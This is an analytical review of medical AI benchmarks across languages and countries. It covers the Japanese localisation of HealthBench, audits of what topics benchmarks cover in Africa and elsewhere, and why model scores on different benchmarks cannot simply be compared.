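Every comparison of translated questions assumes that the right answer stays the same. In some cases it clearly should, such as when a model judges how severe a patient's depression is. Bui and colleagues cite Xu and Hu (2026), who gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 the same mental health tasks in English and Chinese. In Chinese, the models produced more stigmatising answers and underestimated the severity of depression.

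In other cases a different answer may be better, and professionals disagree about how far models should adapt. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should answer medical questions consistently across languages or adapt its answers to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adaptation, but German and Spanish ones did not. The survey included no low-income country, where differences in available treatment would matter most. Bui and colleagues also found no study that tested which approach leads patients to better decisions.

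A translated American exam shows little about whether a model knows local medical practice. MedQA in Zulu tests whether a model can read Zulu and apply American medicine, but not whether it knows what a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal stocks or when to refer a patient from there. A model could score equally well in all 12 GlobMed languages and still make the colposcopy mistake that models made on ENAMED. Because the answer key stays American, a model could lose points for giving the locally correct answer. Translating the criteria for grading conversations has the same drawback.

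INCLUDE-2.0 comes closer, because its questions and answers are from the countries themselves and its region-conditional questions include the cases where the right answer changes by region. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77.7 percent on the region-conditional questions in the original language and 69.7 percent in English. But the instructions named the country each question came from, and a patient who writes to a chatbot may not mention hers.

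## Rewriting HealthBench for Japan

Shohei Hisada's group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology has tested how well HealthBench's conversations and criteria work in Japan. In 2025 the group translated every conversation into Japanese and looked for criteria that didn't fit Japan. In 2026 it had doctors localise 79 conversations and compared the result with a plain translation.

### All 5,000 conversations in Japanese

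In 2025, Hisada and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate the HealthBench conversations into Japanese, write replies in Japanese and grade them. They left the criteria in English and told the grader to apply them to the Japanese replies. GPT-4.1 scored 44.6, compared with the 47.9 OpenAI had reported for the original conversations. Its score fell in all seven themes, most of all in global health, from 39.8 to 33.8.

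| Axis | Original | Japanese | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 63.1 | 39.5 | 23.6 |
| Communication quality | 76.2 | 63.7 | 12.5 |
| Accuracy | 60.4 | 53.6 | 6.8 |
| Completeness | 39.3 | 32.9 | 6.4 |
| Context awareness | 38.1 | 34.3 | 3.8 |

The paper's text gives 58.6 for communication quality in Japanese, which would make that fall larger. Hisada and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 kept its core medical knowledge in Japanese and lost points mainly because its replies didn't match the literal wording of the English criteria. The large falls in instruction following and communication fit this explanation. But those two axes cover only 12 percent of the criteria, so much of the overall loss probably came from accuracy and completeness.

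In one of their examples, a user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The grader marked a protein criterion as not met, partly because the reply didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, which is a poor reason to mark down advice for someone in Japan. But the grader also noted that the reply never recommended eating more protein to feel full, which was the criterion's main point, so the reply might have failed under a Japanese version too.

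The researchers also tested LLM-jp-3.1, an open Japanese model, which scored −6.2. It generally understood the questions but left out safety information. When a user with sickle cell anaemia asked about painkillers, for example, it named two suitable drugs without giving doses or listing the danger signs that call for emergency care.

### Which rubrics fit Japan

Hisada and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each conversation, and its rubric as a whole, would work in Japan.

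| Judgement | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it is | 4,106 (82%) | 1,956 (39%) |
| Usable after changes | 716 (14%) | 2,855 (57%) |
| Not usable | 133 (3%) | 189 (4%) |

The contrast makes sense because people everywhere ask about chest pain and vaccinations, but a good answer often includes a local phone number, drug or guideline. However, the paper overstates the problem by claiming that over 60 percent of the criteria need localising, because Gemini gave one label to each conversation's whole rubric. A typical rubric has 11 criteria. If only 8 percent of criteria needed changes, scattered at random, about 60 percent of such rubrics would still contain at least one that did.

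Some of the labels are also doubtful. Gemini classed one rubric as unusable because a criterion covered short-term use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, on the scalp without a doctor's supervision, and Japan sells clobetasol only on prescription. But the United States also requires a prescription, so the criterion may be bad in both countries, or may assume that the patient already has the drug.

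The study's main weakness is that no Japanese doctor checked the translations, grades or labels. The researchers also ran each test only once, but this matters less with 5,000 conversations. They don't report how GPT-4.1's scores on the rubrics that fit Japan compare with its scores on the others, which would have tested their explanation. If mismatched criteria caused the loss, it should be concentrated in the rubrics that need changes.

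### How doctors localised 79 conversations

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, brought in eight Japanese physicians. Unlike *HealthBench-BR*, which tests recall of Brazilian guidelines with new true-or-false statements, their benchmark keeps HealthBench's conversations and the purpose of each criterion. It also goes further than *HealMed*, whose experts corrected translations without changing which answers counted as right. The work had five steps:

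1. **Translation and sampling.** GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese and estimated how much each conversation needed to change. The researchers kept only conversations with patients and other lay users, and drew 300 candidates from 15 specialties.
2. **Drafting.** GPT-5.5, now with web search, proposed a Japanese version of every message and criterion. It could keep the translation, swap in a local term or rebuild the content, and had to cite Japanese sources for its changes. It was not allowed to change the points or to add, delete, merge or split criteria.
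3. **Revision.** Five specialists worked through 80 of the conversations. For each criterion, they chose the translation or the draft, wrote their own version or deleted it. They could also change the points.
4. **Review.** Two physicians who hadn't worked on a conversation checked each criterion without knowing who or what had written it. In the same session, they judged whether a reply from a commercial model met it.
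5. **Final decisions.** A group of the paper's authors, including physicians, settled the disagreements. They dropped one conversation, a request to translate English into French, because it couldn't be localised.

The rewritten set has 79 conversations with 1,022 criteria, compared with 1,030 in the plain translation. The specialists accepted GPT-5.5's draft for 81 percent of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14 percent and rewrote 4 percent. Both reviewers then approved 94 percent without changes.

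Many edits were simple substitutions, such as replacing American blood-pressure categories with those of the Japanese hypertension society, but others required more thought. In a practice case about cough syrup, changing only the product's name would have led to a correct statement being penalised, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The reviewers also found five criteria where GPT-5.5 had left a foreign assumption. In one, it had replaced a foreign institution's name with a Japanese one, but the service in question doesn't exist in Japan.

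About a third of the problems the reviewers flagged came from HealthBench itself. One rubric, for a breastfeeding mother taking the antidepressant sertraline, gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses when tired, and took away 10 for recommending such changes without first consulting her psychiatrist. The same advice could trigger both. Another rubric took away 8 points for good advice on what to do while an ambulance is on its way. A third contained an unfinished criterion that read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Errors of this kind affect OpenAI's original scores and carry over into any straight translation.

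### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the translated and the localised version to see what localisation changes, with three replies per conversation. The open model Qwen3.8 27B graded the replies. It agreed with the physicians' final verdicts better than individual physicians agreed with each other (macro F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.76). However, the physicians checked its grading only on the localised criteria, so the comparison assumes that it is also accurate on the translated criteria that localisation changed.

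The table shows eight of the models. The last column gives each model's score on the 335 localised criteria that the researchers classed as adapted to Japanese care.

| Model | Translated | Localised | Criteria adapted to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55.6 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| Weblab-MedLLM | 51.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.7 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
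| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.2 | 49.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 42.1 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 38.6 | 42.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.8 | 31.7 | 21.1 |

The average over all 18 models rose from 42.4 to 45.1, and the commercial models gained most. To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models and counts how many keep the same order:

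τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of models, *C* is the number of pairs of models in the same order on both versions, and *D* is the number that swap places. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Eighteen models make 153 pairs. Between the translated and localised versions, 139 pairs kept their order and 14 swapped, so tau is (139 − 14) ÷ 153, or 0.817.

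Some of the changes in rank mean little. Qwen3 32B dropped from ninth to fourteenth although its score changed by less than a point, because several mid-ranked models have similar scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's rise is more substantial, from two points behind Weblab-MedLLM, a Japanese medical model, to six points ahead. The top two models and the bottom three were the same on both versions.

Despite this stability, translation alone may not be enough, because localising the criteria changed some of the grader's verdicts. In 44 of the 79 conversations, localisation changed the criteria but not the users' messages, so the researchers could grade the same replies under both rubrics. The grader reversed its verdict on 7.3 percent of the criteria that were identical in both versions, which measures its inconsistency when it judges the same thing twice. It reversed 17.7 percent where the wording had changed.

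The 17.7 percent combines different kinds of change. The grader reversed 10.7 percent of its verdicts when GPT-5.5 had only rephrased the translated criterion, which is not far above the level of noise, and 25.5 percent when the criterion had been adapted to Japanese care. The grader's inconsistency would account for less than a third of the reversals on adapted criteria.

### One chest-pain reply under two rubrics

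In one of the 44 conversations, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a user asked for help with acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 replied in Japanese that the user should call 119 for an ambulance and not drive, and mentioned #7119, a telephone advice line. This is sound advice in Japan, where the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Making the Most of the Ambulance Service* (2022) tells adults to call 119 if they feel tightness or pressure in the chest for two or three minutes, and to call #7119 if they are unsure whether they need an ambulance.

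The reply scored 51 under the translated rubric. One criterion, worth 9 points, required Brazilian emergency numbers, which are useless in Japan. Another deducted points because the reply didn't tell the user to take aspirin. The same reply scored 84 under the localised rubric, although the verdict changed on only 4 of the 25 criteria.

None of the 54 replies from the 18 models met the translated criterion on emergency numbers, but 48 met the localised version. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number.

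This example shows how a ranking can stay stable while individual verdicts are wrong. Every model missed the same 9 points because of the faulty criterion, so none gained an advantage. Other changes partly cancelled each other out, and the average score across the 44 conversations rose by only 1.8 points, which could be chance.

The translated and rewritten versions would lead to the same choice between Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3 8B for a Japanese service, but the translated one would badly mislead someone checking whether a chatbot's emergency advice is safe in Japan. Using the translated criteria as a training reward would be even worse, because a model could learn to give Brazilian phone numbers to people in Japan.

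The Brazilian criterion was reasonable for the original conversation, because a person writing in Brazilian Portuguese is probably in Brazil. Translation removed that clue but left the Brazilian numbers in the rubric, so the problem isn't only that HealthBench is American.

### A similar problem in India

A criterion can also be wrong for the user even when nothing has been translated. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) tested Myna Bolo, a sexual and reproductive health chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai, on HealthBench questions, most of them in English. HealthBench's grader gave Myna Bolo's 244 answers consistently low scores.

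When a user asked whether she could breastfeed in public, Myna Bolo replied that Indian law doesn't forbid it and suggested a shawl for privacy, but the criterion required American law and a comparison between countries. When asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, it gave Indian prices and noted that government hospitals fit coils for free, but the criterion required American insurance rules and prices in dollars.

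Some of the low scores were fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, crying every day and unable to sleep, and asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and advised her to consult a doctor. The criterion required examples of antidepressants, and Dey and colleagues argue that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs. But in India, as elsewhere, a reply to a woman with possible postnatal depression should at least make clear that she may have a treatable illness and needs care soon.

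The study is small and qualitative. Two of its authors identified the themes, and the group worked with the charity that built the chatbot. The paper doesn't report how many of the low scores came from local differences, but it does show that the problem also occurs outside Japan.

### Does training on Japanese text help?

The 2026 study also offers some evidence that further training on local-language text helps close a local knowledge gap. Researchers made the Swallow models by training Qwen3 further on Japanese text. The 8-billion-parameter Swallow scored 17 points higher than the original Qwen3 on the criteria adapted to Japan (38.5 compared with 21.1). It also gained 11 points on both accuracy and completeness, so part of the improvement was general. At 32 billion parameters, the gain on the adapted criteria was only about 6 to 8 points.

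Weblab-MedLLM, trained on material generated from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams, scored only 1.4 points higher on the adapted criteria than gpt-oss-120b, the model it builds on. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers ran the two models in different formats. No open model with Japanese or medical training matched Claude, which scored about 67.

### How far 79 conversations can go

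The 79 conversations aren't a random sample of HealthBench. They deliberately include many that needed changes, because GPT-5.5 had rated only 30 of the 300 candidates usable as they were, and they exclude conversations with health workers. The 17.7 percent reversal rate therefore applies to the altered criteria in this set, and the rate for a full Japanese HealthBench could be quite different. Regardless of sample size, the emergency-number case alone shows that translated criteria can misjudge good Japanese advice.

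Expanding the set would be affordable. The physicians received about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of planned work. At the same rate, all 5,000 conversations would cost about 54 million yen. Some conversations, like the French translation, would have to be dropped, and doctors would have to update the criteria as Japanese guidelines and vaccination policies change.

Using GPT-5.5 as the drafter is a more serious concern, because the models tested include others from OpenAI. If the drafts favoured the style or knowledge of OpenAI's models, those models should have gained most from localisation, but GPT-6.1 Sol gained 7.7 points, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 (7.8) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (7.1), and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gained only 1.5. The grader, Qwen3.8 27B, was also among the models tested, but regrading nine models with Gemini 3.8 Flash produced almost the same average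 gain.

The drafts could still favour leading models in general. GPT-5.5 drew on Japanese government pages and medical guidelines that other large models have probably also seen in training. It also tended to lengthen criteria by adding conditions, and the specialists accepted most of its proposals. The plan gave reviewers 15 minutes per conversation, or about a minute per criterion, including the time to grade a reply. That is enough time to catch a wrong phone number, but probably not to notice that something important is missing.

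The final version has only ten criteria that weren't in the translation, so it will usually lack anything Japanese doctors would want a reply to cover that was missing from the original HealthBench criteria. To estimate how much is missing, Japanese doctors could write rubrics for a few of the same conversations without seeing the original criteria or the drafts, and these could be compared with the localised rubrics.

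## What the benchmarks leave out: audits of their content

Rewriting a criterion for another country doesn't help with a disease that no question mentions. To find such omissions, several research groups have sorted and counted the questions in existing benchmarks without running a model on them. A count can show that a benchmark provides no evidence of how models perform on a topic, but not that they perform badly on it.

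### African diseases in English question sets

In *Mind the Gap*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 papers that evaluated language models on medicine and found 19 English question sets in them. They examined how well these sets cover malaria, HIV, tuberculosis, sickle cell disease and neglected tropical diseases (infections such as sleeping sickness that mostly affect poor communities), and whether the questions follow African guidelines. The same Kenyan group objected to HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion.

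The researchers analysed six sets in detail: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MMLU's medical subjects, AfriMed-QA and their own Alama Health QA. They measured how often each set mentions the diseases. Experts then rated questions, without knowing which set they came from, for clinical relevance, agreement with guidelines, clarity, plausibility of the wrong options, and fit with local language and culture.

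Alama had the highest share of questions on malaria (7.7 percent), tuberculosis (5.2) and HIV (4.1), and more than 40 percent of all mentions of neglected tropical diseases across the six sets. AfriMed-QA came second. Sickle cell disease, which is far more common in Africa than elsewhere, didn't appear in three of the sets. The experts gave Alama the highest ratings for relevance and agreement with guidelines, and PubMedQA the lowest for clinical usefulness.

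The absences are the most reliable part of this result, because a set with no sickle cell questions can't test knowledge of sickle cell disease. The shares are harder to interpret, because a question can mention a disease without testing it. In the MedQA question about the traveller to Cancún, for example, the tuberculosis bacterium is only a wrong option. A low share can also amount to many questions. If 1 percent of MedMCQA's 193,155 questions concerned malaria, that would be more than 1,900 questions, probably several times as many as Alama has.

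### Alama Health QA

The method behind Alama appears in a separate paper by Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*. The benchmark covers levels 2 and 3 of Kenya's health system, which are roughly its dispensaries, clinics and health centres. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They digitised Kenya's national guidelines, cut them into passages and indexed the passages by meaning.
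2. They gave relevant passages to Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, a small Google model, which wrote patient scenarios, multiple-choice questions and explained answers in English and Swahili.
3. Kenyan physicians revised the material.
4. Experts reviewed it blind for accuracy, clarity and cultural fit.

The result is a set of several thousand questions on common outpatient conditions, each with an answer that can be checked against a guideline. AfriMed-QA's questions have no such link to guidelines, and its mix of 32 specialties reflects who contributed to it. The researchers also propose tests beyond accuracy. "Needle in the Haystack" checks whether a model identifies a rare disease among ordinary cases, and "Decision Points" follows the model's reasoning step by step. They report that models did significantly worse on the localised scenarios.

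Linking questions to guidelines favours models trained on those guidelines, as in the Brazilian tests. Researchers also have to choose which guidelines to use, and a study cited in Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark* found more than 90 in use among frontline workers in Kenyan primary care. The share of questions on malaria may depend as much on how many passages the researchers drew from the malaria guideline as on how many patients have malaria.

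The same 16 people wrote both papers, several of them at Qhala, the Nairobi company behind Alama. They designed a benchmark to cover Kenyan priorities, chose the measure for comparing it with others, and found that it ranked first. Its lead in agreement with guidelines was almost inevitable because its questions came from guidelines. Hiding the source from raters helps, but a Kenyan doctor can probably recognise a question based on a Kenyan treatment protocol.

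The conflict matters mainly for the ratings. Doctors from Ghana or Malawi with no part in the project could repeat them, which would also show whether Alama is useful outside Kenya. The conflict doesn't affect the finding that other sets contain few questions on these diseases, which anyone can check because the questions are public. The same conflict arises whenever researchers report a gap and release a benchmark to fill it. *ADRD-Bench* (2026), for example, counts the dementia questions in common benchmarks and introduces a new dementia benchmark.

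### Do HealthBench Professional's criteria follow guidelines?

Researchers can audit grading criteria as well as questions. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, checks the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against clinical guidelines. Gemini 3 Flash set aside 150 criteria that weren't about medicine, such as those on formatting, then searched for a guideline passage to support each of the rest.

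| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not about medicine | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89 percent of the 985 clinical criteria, or 86 percent after allowing for the model's errors. This weakens the objection that doctors' criteria mostly reflect personal habit, at least for this benchmark. It doesn't resolve the concern about regional bias, because the supporting guideline may come from a country other than the patient's.

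### Benchmarks by disease and specialty

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted whole benchmarks instead of questions. From 482 publications they selected 56 benchmarks, including MedQA, HealthBench and AfriMed-QA. They required at least 50 citations for those published before 2023. They sorted the 56 by disease, using the chapters of the World Health Organization's ICD-11 classification, and by specialty, using the Chinese health ministry's list of hospital departments.

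Diseases of the muscles, bones and joints appeared in the most benchmarks (16), followed by skin diseases (15), respiratory diseases (14) and cancers (13). Mental disorders and diseases of the blood and immune system were among the least covered. Among specialties, surgery appeared in the most benchmarks (12) and general practice in 11, while rehabilitation, occupational health and child health care appeared in few. The researchers think the well-covered diseases are those with many public images, such as X-rays and pathology slides. This is plausible, since many of the 56 benchmarks consist of medical images with questions attached.

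They combined the two counts into a coverage score:

coverage = (disease chapters covered + departments covered) ÷ (all disease chapters + all departments)

The average benchmark covered 21.8 percent. The formula gives the same credit for one question on a disease as for a thousand. It also counts some fields twice, because a skin question can count toward both a disease chapter and the dermatology department.

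The counts look too low. More than 14 benchmarks almost certainly cover respiratory disease, since MedQA, MedMCQA and many others on the list contain questions on lung disease. The researchers scored benchmarks from papers, code repositories and websites, so the count may reflect the fields that developers described. GPT-4o suggested scores on a 46-point checklist, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and corrected them. The three agreed well on five benchmarks that they all scored, but one person did the first scoring for each of the others.

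*Beyond the Leaderboard* is therefore better evidence of where developers have concentrated their work than of how many questions exist on a disease. Its count of languages is more reliable, because a benchmark's language is easy to identify. English appears in 45 of the 56 benchmarks and Chinese in 17, while languages such as Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi each appear in two to six.

The places described in benchmark tasks are just as concentrated. *InclusionMed* could identify a country or region for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, but not for the other 696. Of those 338 tasks, 318 were set in the United States and only 20 in the rest of the world. Africa alone has 23 percent of the global disease burden, according to an Africa CDC figure in The Standard's *Data you can't see is care you can't give*.

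### What patients ask in six benchmarks

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined individual questions from six public benchmarks of consumer health questions. The researchers, all Apple employees, combined the benchmarks and removed 1,327 questions that appeared to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. They used GPT-5.2 to label most of these on 16 features, including the user's purpose, the diseases mentioned and whether the message contained test results. They used simple rules to label the questions that were based on Fitbit data.

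| Source | Questions | Managing a condition | Laboratory results | Raw medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA (web searches) | 3,173 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MashQA (web searches) | 3,490 | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| MedRedQA (online forum) | 5,081 | 11.0% | 17.7% | 1.8% |
| HealthBench | 3,692 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Two Fitbit sets | 3,271 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 18,707 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |

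Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks barely test tasks patients increasingly want chatbots to do, such as explaining a blood test or a discharge summary. Nine in ten of the questions with laboratory results come from a single benchmark, MedRedQA. Questions involving children and adults over 65 are also rare, at 6.4 and 4.6 percent respectively, and three-quarters of those involving older adults are Fitbit cases about sleep and exercise.

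Suicidal thoughts appear in 73 questions and self-harm in 36, together under 0.7 percent of the total. Most of these questions are forum posts. At most 14 are in HealthBench, the only one of the six benchmarks built from conversations. HealthBench therefore provides almost no evidence of how a chatbot responds, over several messages, to someone in danger.

The overall percentages depend heavily on how the researchers combined the sets. The 3,271 Fitbit questions come from only 857 cases, which the researchers expanded into three or five questions each. Without the Fitbit questions, the share of questions about managing a condition rises from 5.5 to 6.7 percent. The totals also depend on the counting rule. Diabetes is the main topic of 244 questions, but 350 mention it.

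Two physicians checked GPT-5.2's labels for 80 HealthBench questions and judged 97 percent reasonable. They checked only the labels for purpose, topic and level of risk, and rating an existing label is easier than choosing one. Among the other labels, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of those for disease and 83 percent of those for test results and similar data, so small differences in those categories mean little.

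The finding on chronic disease is the most debatable. Rajkomar and colleagues compare the 5.5 percent of questions assigned to chronic disease with the 39 percent of visits to American doctors' offices that are mainly about a chronic condition. But they gave each question only one purpose, and questions about medicines had their own category, which held 9.0 percent. A question about raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug would probably be counted there. Even if every medicine question concerned a chronic disease, the share would be 14.5 percent, still well below 39 percent.

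Visits may also be the wrong comparison, because people with diabetes see a doctor regularly for prescriptions and check-ups and may have little reason to ask a chatbot each time. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned a person's own symptoms or the management of a condition. Those two purposes account for about 30 percent of questions in the six benchmarks, so by this measure they aren't underrepresented.

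### Malaria's share of questions and deaths

The choice of comparison matters even more for a disease concentrated in one region. Malaria appears in 39 of the 18,707 questions, or 0.21 percent. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 569,000 people in its African Region in 2023. That is about 6 percent of the region's roughly nine to ten million deaths from all causes, nearly 30 times malaria's share of the questions.

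HealthBench does better, with 29 of the 39 malaria questions. These make up 0.8 percent of its consumer conversations, so malaria's share of deaths is about eight times its share of the conversations. In Alama, malaria's share is 7.7 percent, slightly above its share of deaths.

Malaria's share of the years of life lost is higher than its 6 percent share of deaths, because most people who die of it are young children. Americans have around 2,000 cases a year, nearly all caught abroad, and very few deaths. The 0.21 percent of questions about malaria is therefore more than its share of illness in the United States, but it is too little for a chatbot used in Ghana.

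The African figures are also uncertain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that estimates of disease burden rest on weak data in many parts of sub-Saharan Africa. A benchmark that matches these estimates exactly will reproduce their errors. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for clinics in eastern Uganda, had to base its disease probabilities on its developers' clinical knowledge rather than patient data.

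### Should the questions match the illness?

The audits by Mutisya and colleagues and by Rajkomar and colleagues both assume that a benchmark should broadly resemble the illness in the population it is for. The main advantage is a score with a clear meaning. If 39 percent of a clinic's patients have malaria and 39 percent of the questions are about malaria, the overall accuracy estimates how often the model would be right with that clinic's patients. Matching also keeps arbitrary choices by exam writers, such as the many homeopathy questions in HealthQA-BR, from deciding the score. And because developers work to improve the scores they report, matching directs their effort to common diseases.

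A benchmark matched to disease frequency has too few questions on rare diseases to measure accuracy on them reliably. To estimate an accuracy of about 90 percent to within five points, researchers need roughly 140 questions on a disease. If that disease makes up 0.21 percent of the benchmark, the whole benchmark would need about 66,000 questions. Frequency also doesn't reflect danger. Meningitis is much rarer than a cold, but a patient may die if a model mistakes it for one. This is the reason for Alama's rare-disease test and HealthBench's emergency theme.

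Rajkomar and colleagues object that chronic disease gets too small a share of the questions given how common it is, and that suicidal crises get too small a share given how dangerous they are. Each objection is reasonable, but no single mixture of questions can satisfy both.

It helps to separate the number of questions on a disease from its weight in the score. Developers can write enough questions on every important disease, including the rare ones, and then calculate

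overall score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

where *a* is the accuracy on each disease and *w* is that disease's share of patients. Here is an invented example for a clinic with only three kinds of patient.

| Disease | Share of patients | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory infection | 60% | 200 | 95% |
| Malaria | 39% | 200 | 85% |
| Meningitis | 1% | 200 | 50% |

The plain average of 77 percent understates how well the model would do on an ordinary day. The weighted score is 91 percent even though the model misses half the cases of meningitis, so a clinic needs a separate minimum score for each dangerous disease as well as the weighted score. A hospital in another country could use the same questions with its own weights.

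Weighting can't help with topics that a benchmark has no questions on, such as sickle cell disease in three of the sets that Mutisya and colleagues examined. Weighting also requires developers to publish what their benchmarks contain and how models score on each part. Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a standard profile of its questions, much as clinical trial reports describe their patients. They have released software that produces this profile automatically.

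## How the gaps compare across benchmarks

GPT-4o is useful for comparing the gaps because it has scores on all four main benchmarks, although OpenAI released it in May 2024 and has since replaced it several times. The table also includes five models with scores on at least two of the benchmarks. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for HealthBench's rubric scores.

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA, expert questions | HealthQA-BR | HealthBench |
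|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.0 | 71.8 | 71.8 | — |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7 | 61.9 | 35.4 | — |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.1 | 92 (25 questions) | 85.3 | — |
| o3 | 93.3 | 84 (25 questions) | — | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1 | 76 (25 questions) | — | — |

Compared with its MedQA score, GPT-4o seems to score 9 points lower on AfriMed-QA, 3 points lower on HealthQA-BR and 56 points lower on HealthBench. The other models don't follow this pattern. GPT-4o mini dropped about 2 points on both AfriMed-QA and HealthQA-BR. Llama 3.1 8B dropped less than one point on AfriMed-QA and 27 on HealthQA-BR. DeepSeek R1 had its best score on AfriMed-QA, but that 92 percent was 23 right answers out of 25, which fits a true accuracy anywhere from 75 to 98 percent.

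Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the table, scored 95 percent on MedQA, 99 on Brazil's ENAMED and 76 on AfriMed-QA. The AfriMed-QA score again comes from only 25 questions, so it is weak evidence of a large gap on African medical questions.

### Why the scores can't be subtracted

Differences in the number of answer options explain little of the variation in GPT-4o's scores across benchmarks. After correction for blind guessing, its scores are about 84 percent on MedQA, 74 percent on AfriMed-QA and 81 percent on HealthQA-BR, and the gaps between them are nearly the same as before the correction.

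An extra plausible wrong option can lower a score by more than blind guessing would predict, because it can mislead a model that half knows the answer. *Medmarks*, which ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, included 308 exam-style questions in both a four-option and a five-option version. A model that knew 60 percent of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 70 percent with four options and 68 percent with five. Some models, mainly small ones, lost much more than two points when the researchers added the fifth option and shuffled the order.

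Shuffling the answer options alone can also make scores vary more between runs. On a set of 100 questions, the best and worst runs of xAI's Grok 4 differed by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the options and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffled options.

Differences between the questions themselves can produce much larger gaps. Averaged over the models in *Medmarks*, accuracy was 78 percent on MedQA, 66 percent on MedMCQA and 24 percent on the expert-level MedXpertQA. MedMCQA comes from Indian exams, and its shortfall against MedQA is larger than GPT-4o's drop on AfriMed-QA. That shortfall may not reflect an Indian knowledge gap, because more of MedMCQA's questions ask for a single fact and some are broken. A practising physician who reviewed a sample found one that asks only what "blockers" are indicated in,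 presumably meaning beta-blockers, and another whose four options are just the letters A to D.

The same physician found MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph, heart tracing or study summary. The researchers don't report how common these are. A model may sometimes infer the answer from the rest of the text, but a score near 100 percent on MedQA probably includes some correct answers to questions a doctor would call unanswerable.

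The benchmarks compare differently again when human results are included. GPT-4o's score on HealthQA-BR is 20 to 25 points above the usual pass mark, while AfriMed-QA has no published student scores. GPT-4o's 32 on HealthBench, the lowest number in its row, is still well above the 13 that physicians scored without AI. MedHELM is another suite of medical benchmarks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* collects human results from the papers that introduced some of its tests, but cautions that they aren't directly comparable because the studies used different tasks, experts and scoring methods.

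A one-point gain also represents different amounts of improvement on different tests. *Grading Dimensions*, an online review of medical benchmarks, highlights the 28-point rise on HealthBench from GPT-4o to o3. The same models are about 5 points apart on MedQA, where GPT-4o had little room to improve.

A score can also depend on how researchers run the test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35 percent on HealthQA-BR but 67 percent (60 of 90 questions) on ENAMED. Both exams are in Portuguese, and GPT-4o mini did about equally well on them (72 and 74 percent), so neither language nor difficulty explains Llama's gap well. The most likely cause is the prompt or the way the scoring program read the answers. D'addario required models to reply with a single letter. Medmarks found that models could choose the right option and still lose the point because of formatting, so its scoring program also accepts the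 text of the answer. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer.

### What would make the scores comparable

Researchers can put two exams on one scale only if the exams share questions or candidates. For example, they could add the same 100 questions to AfriMed-QA and HealthQA-BR, with experts translating them into Portuguese. If a model did equally well on the shared questions in both exams but worse on the rest of AfriMed-QA than on the rest of HealthQA-BR, the gap would come from the African questions being harder, faulty or about things the model didn't know.

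Giving MedQA and AfriMed-QA to the same panel of American and Ghanaian doctors could show how much of a model's score gap comes from difficulty rather than missing knowledge. If the panel scored 7 points lower on AfriMed-QA, only 2 points of GPT-4o's 9-point drop would need another explanation. If the panel did equally well on both, difficulty would explain none of the drop. The panel would need doctors from both countries because each group would probably find the other's exam harder.

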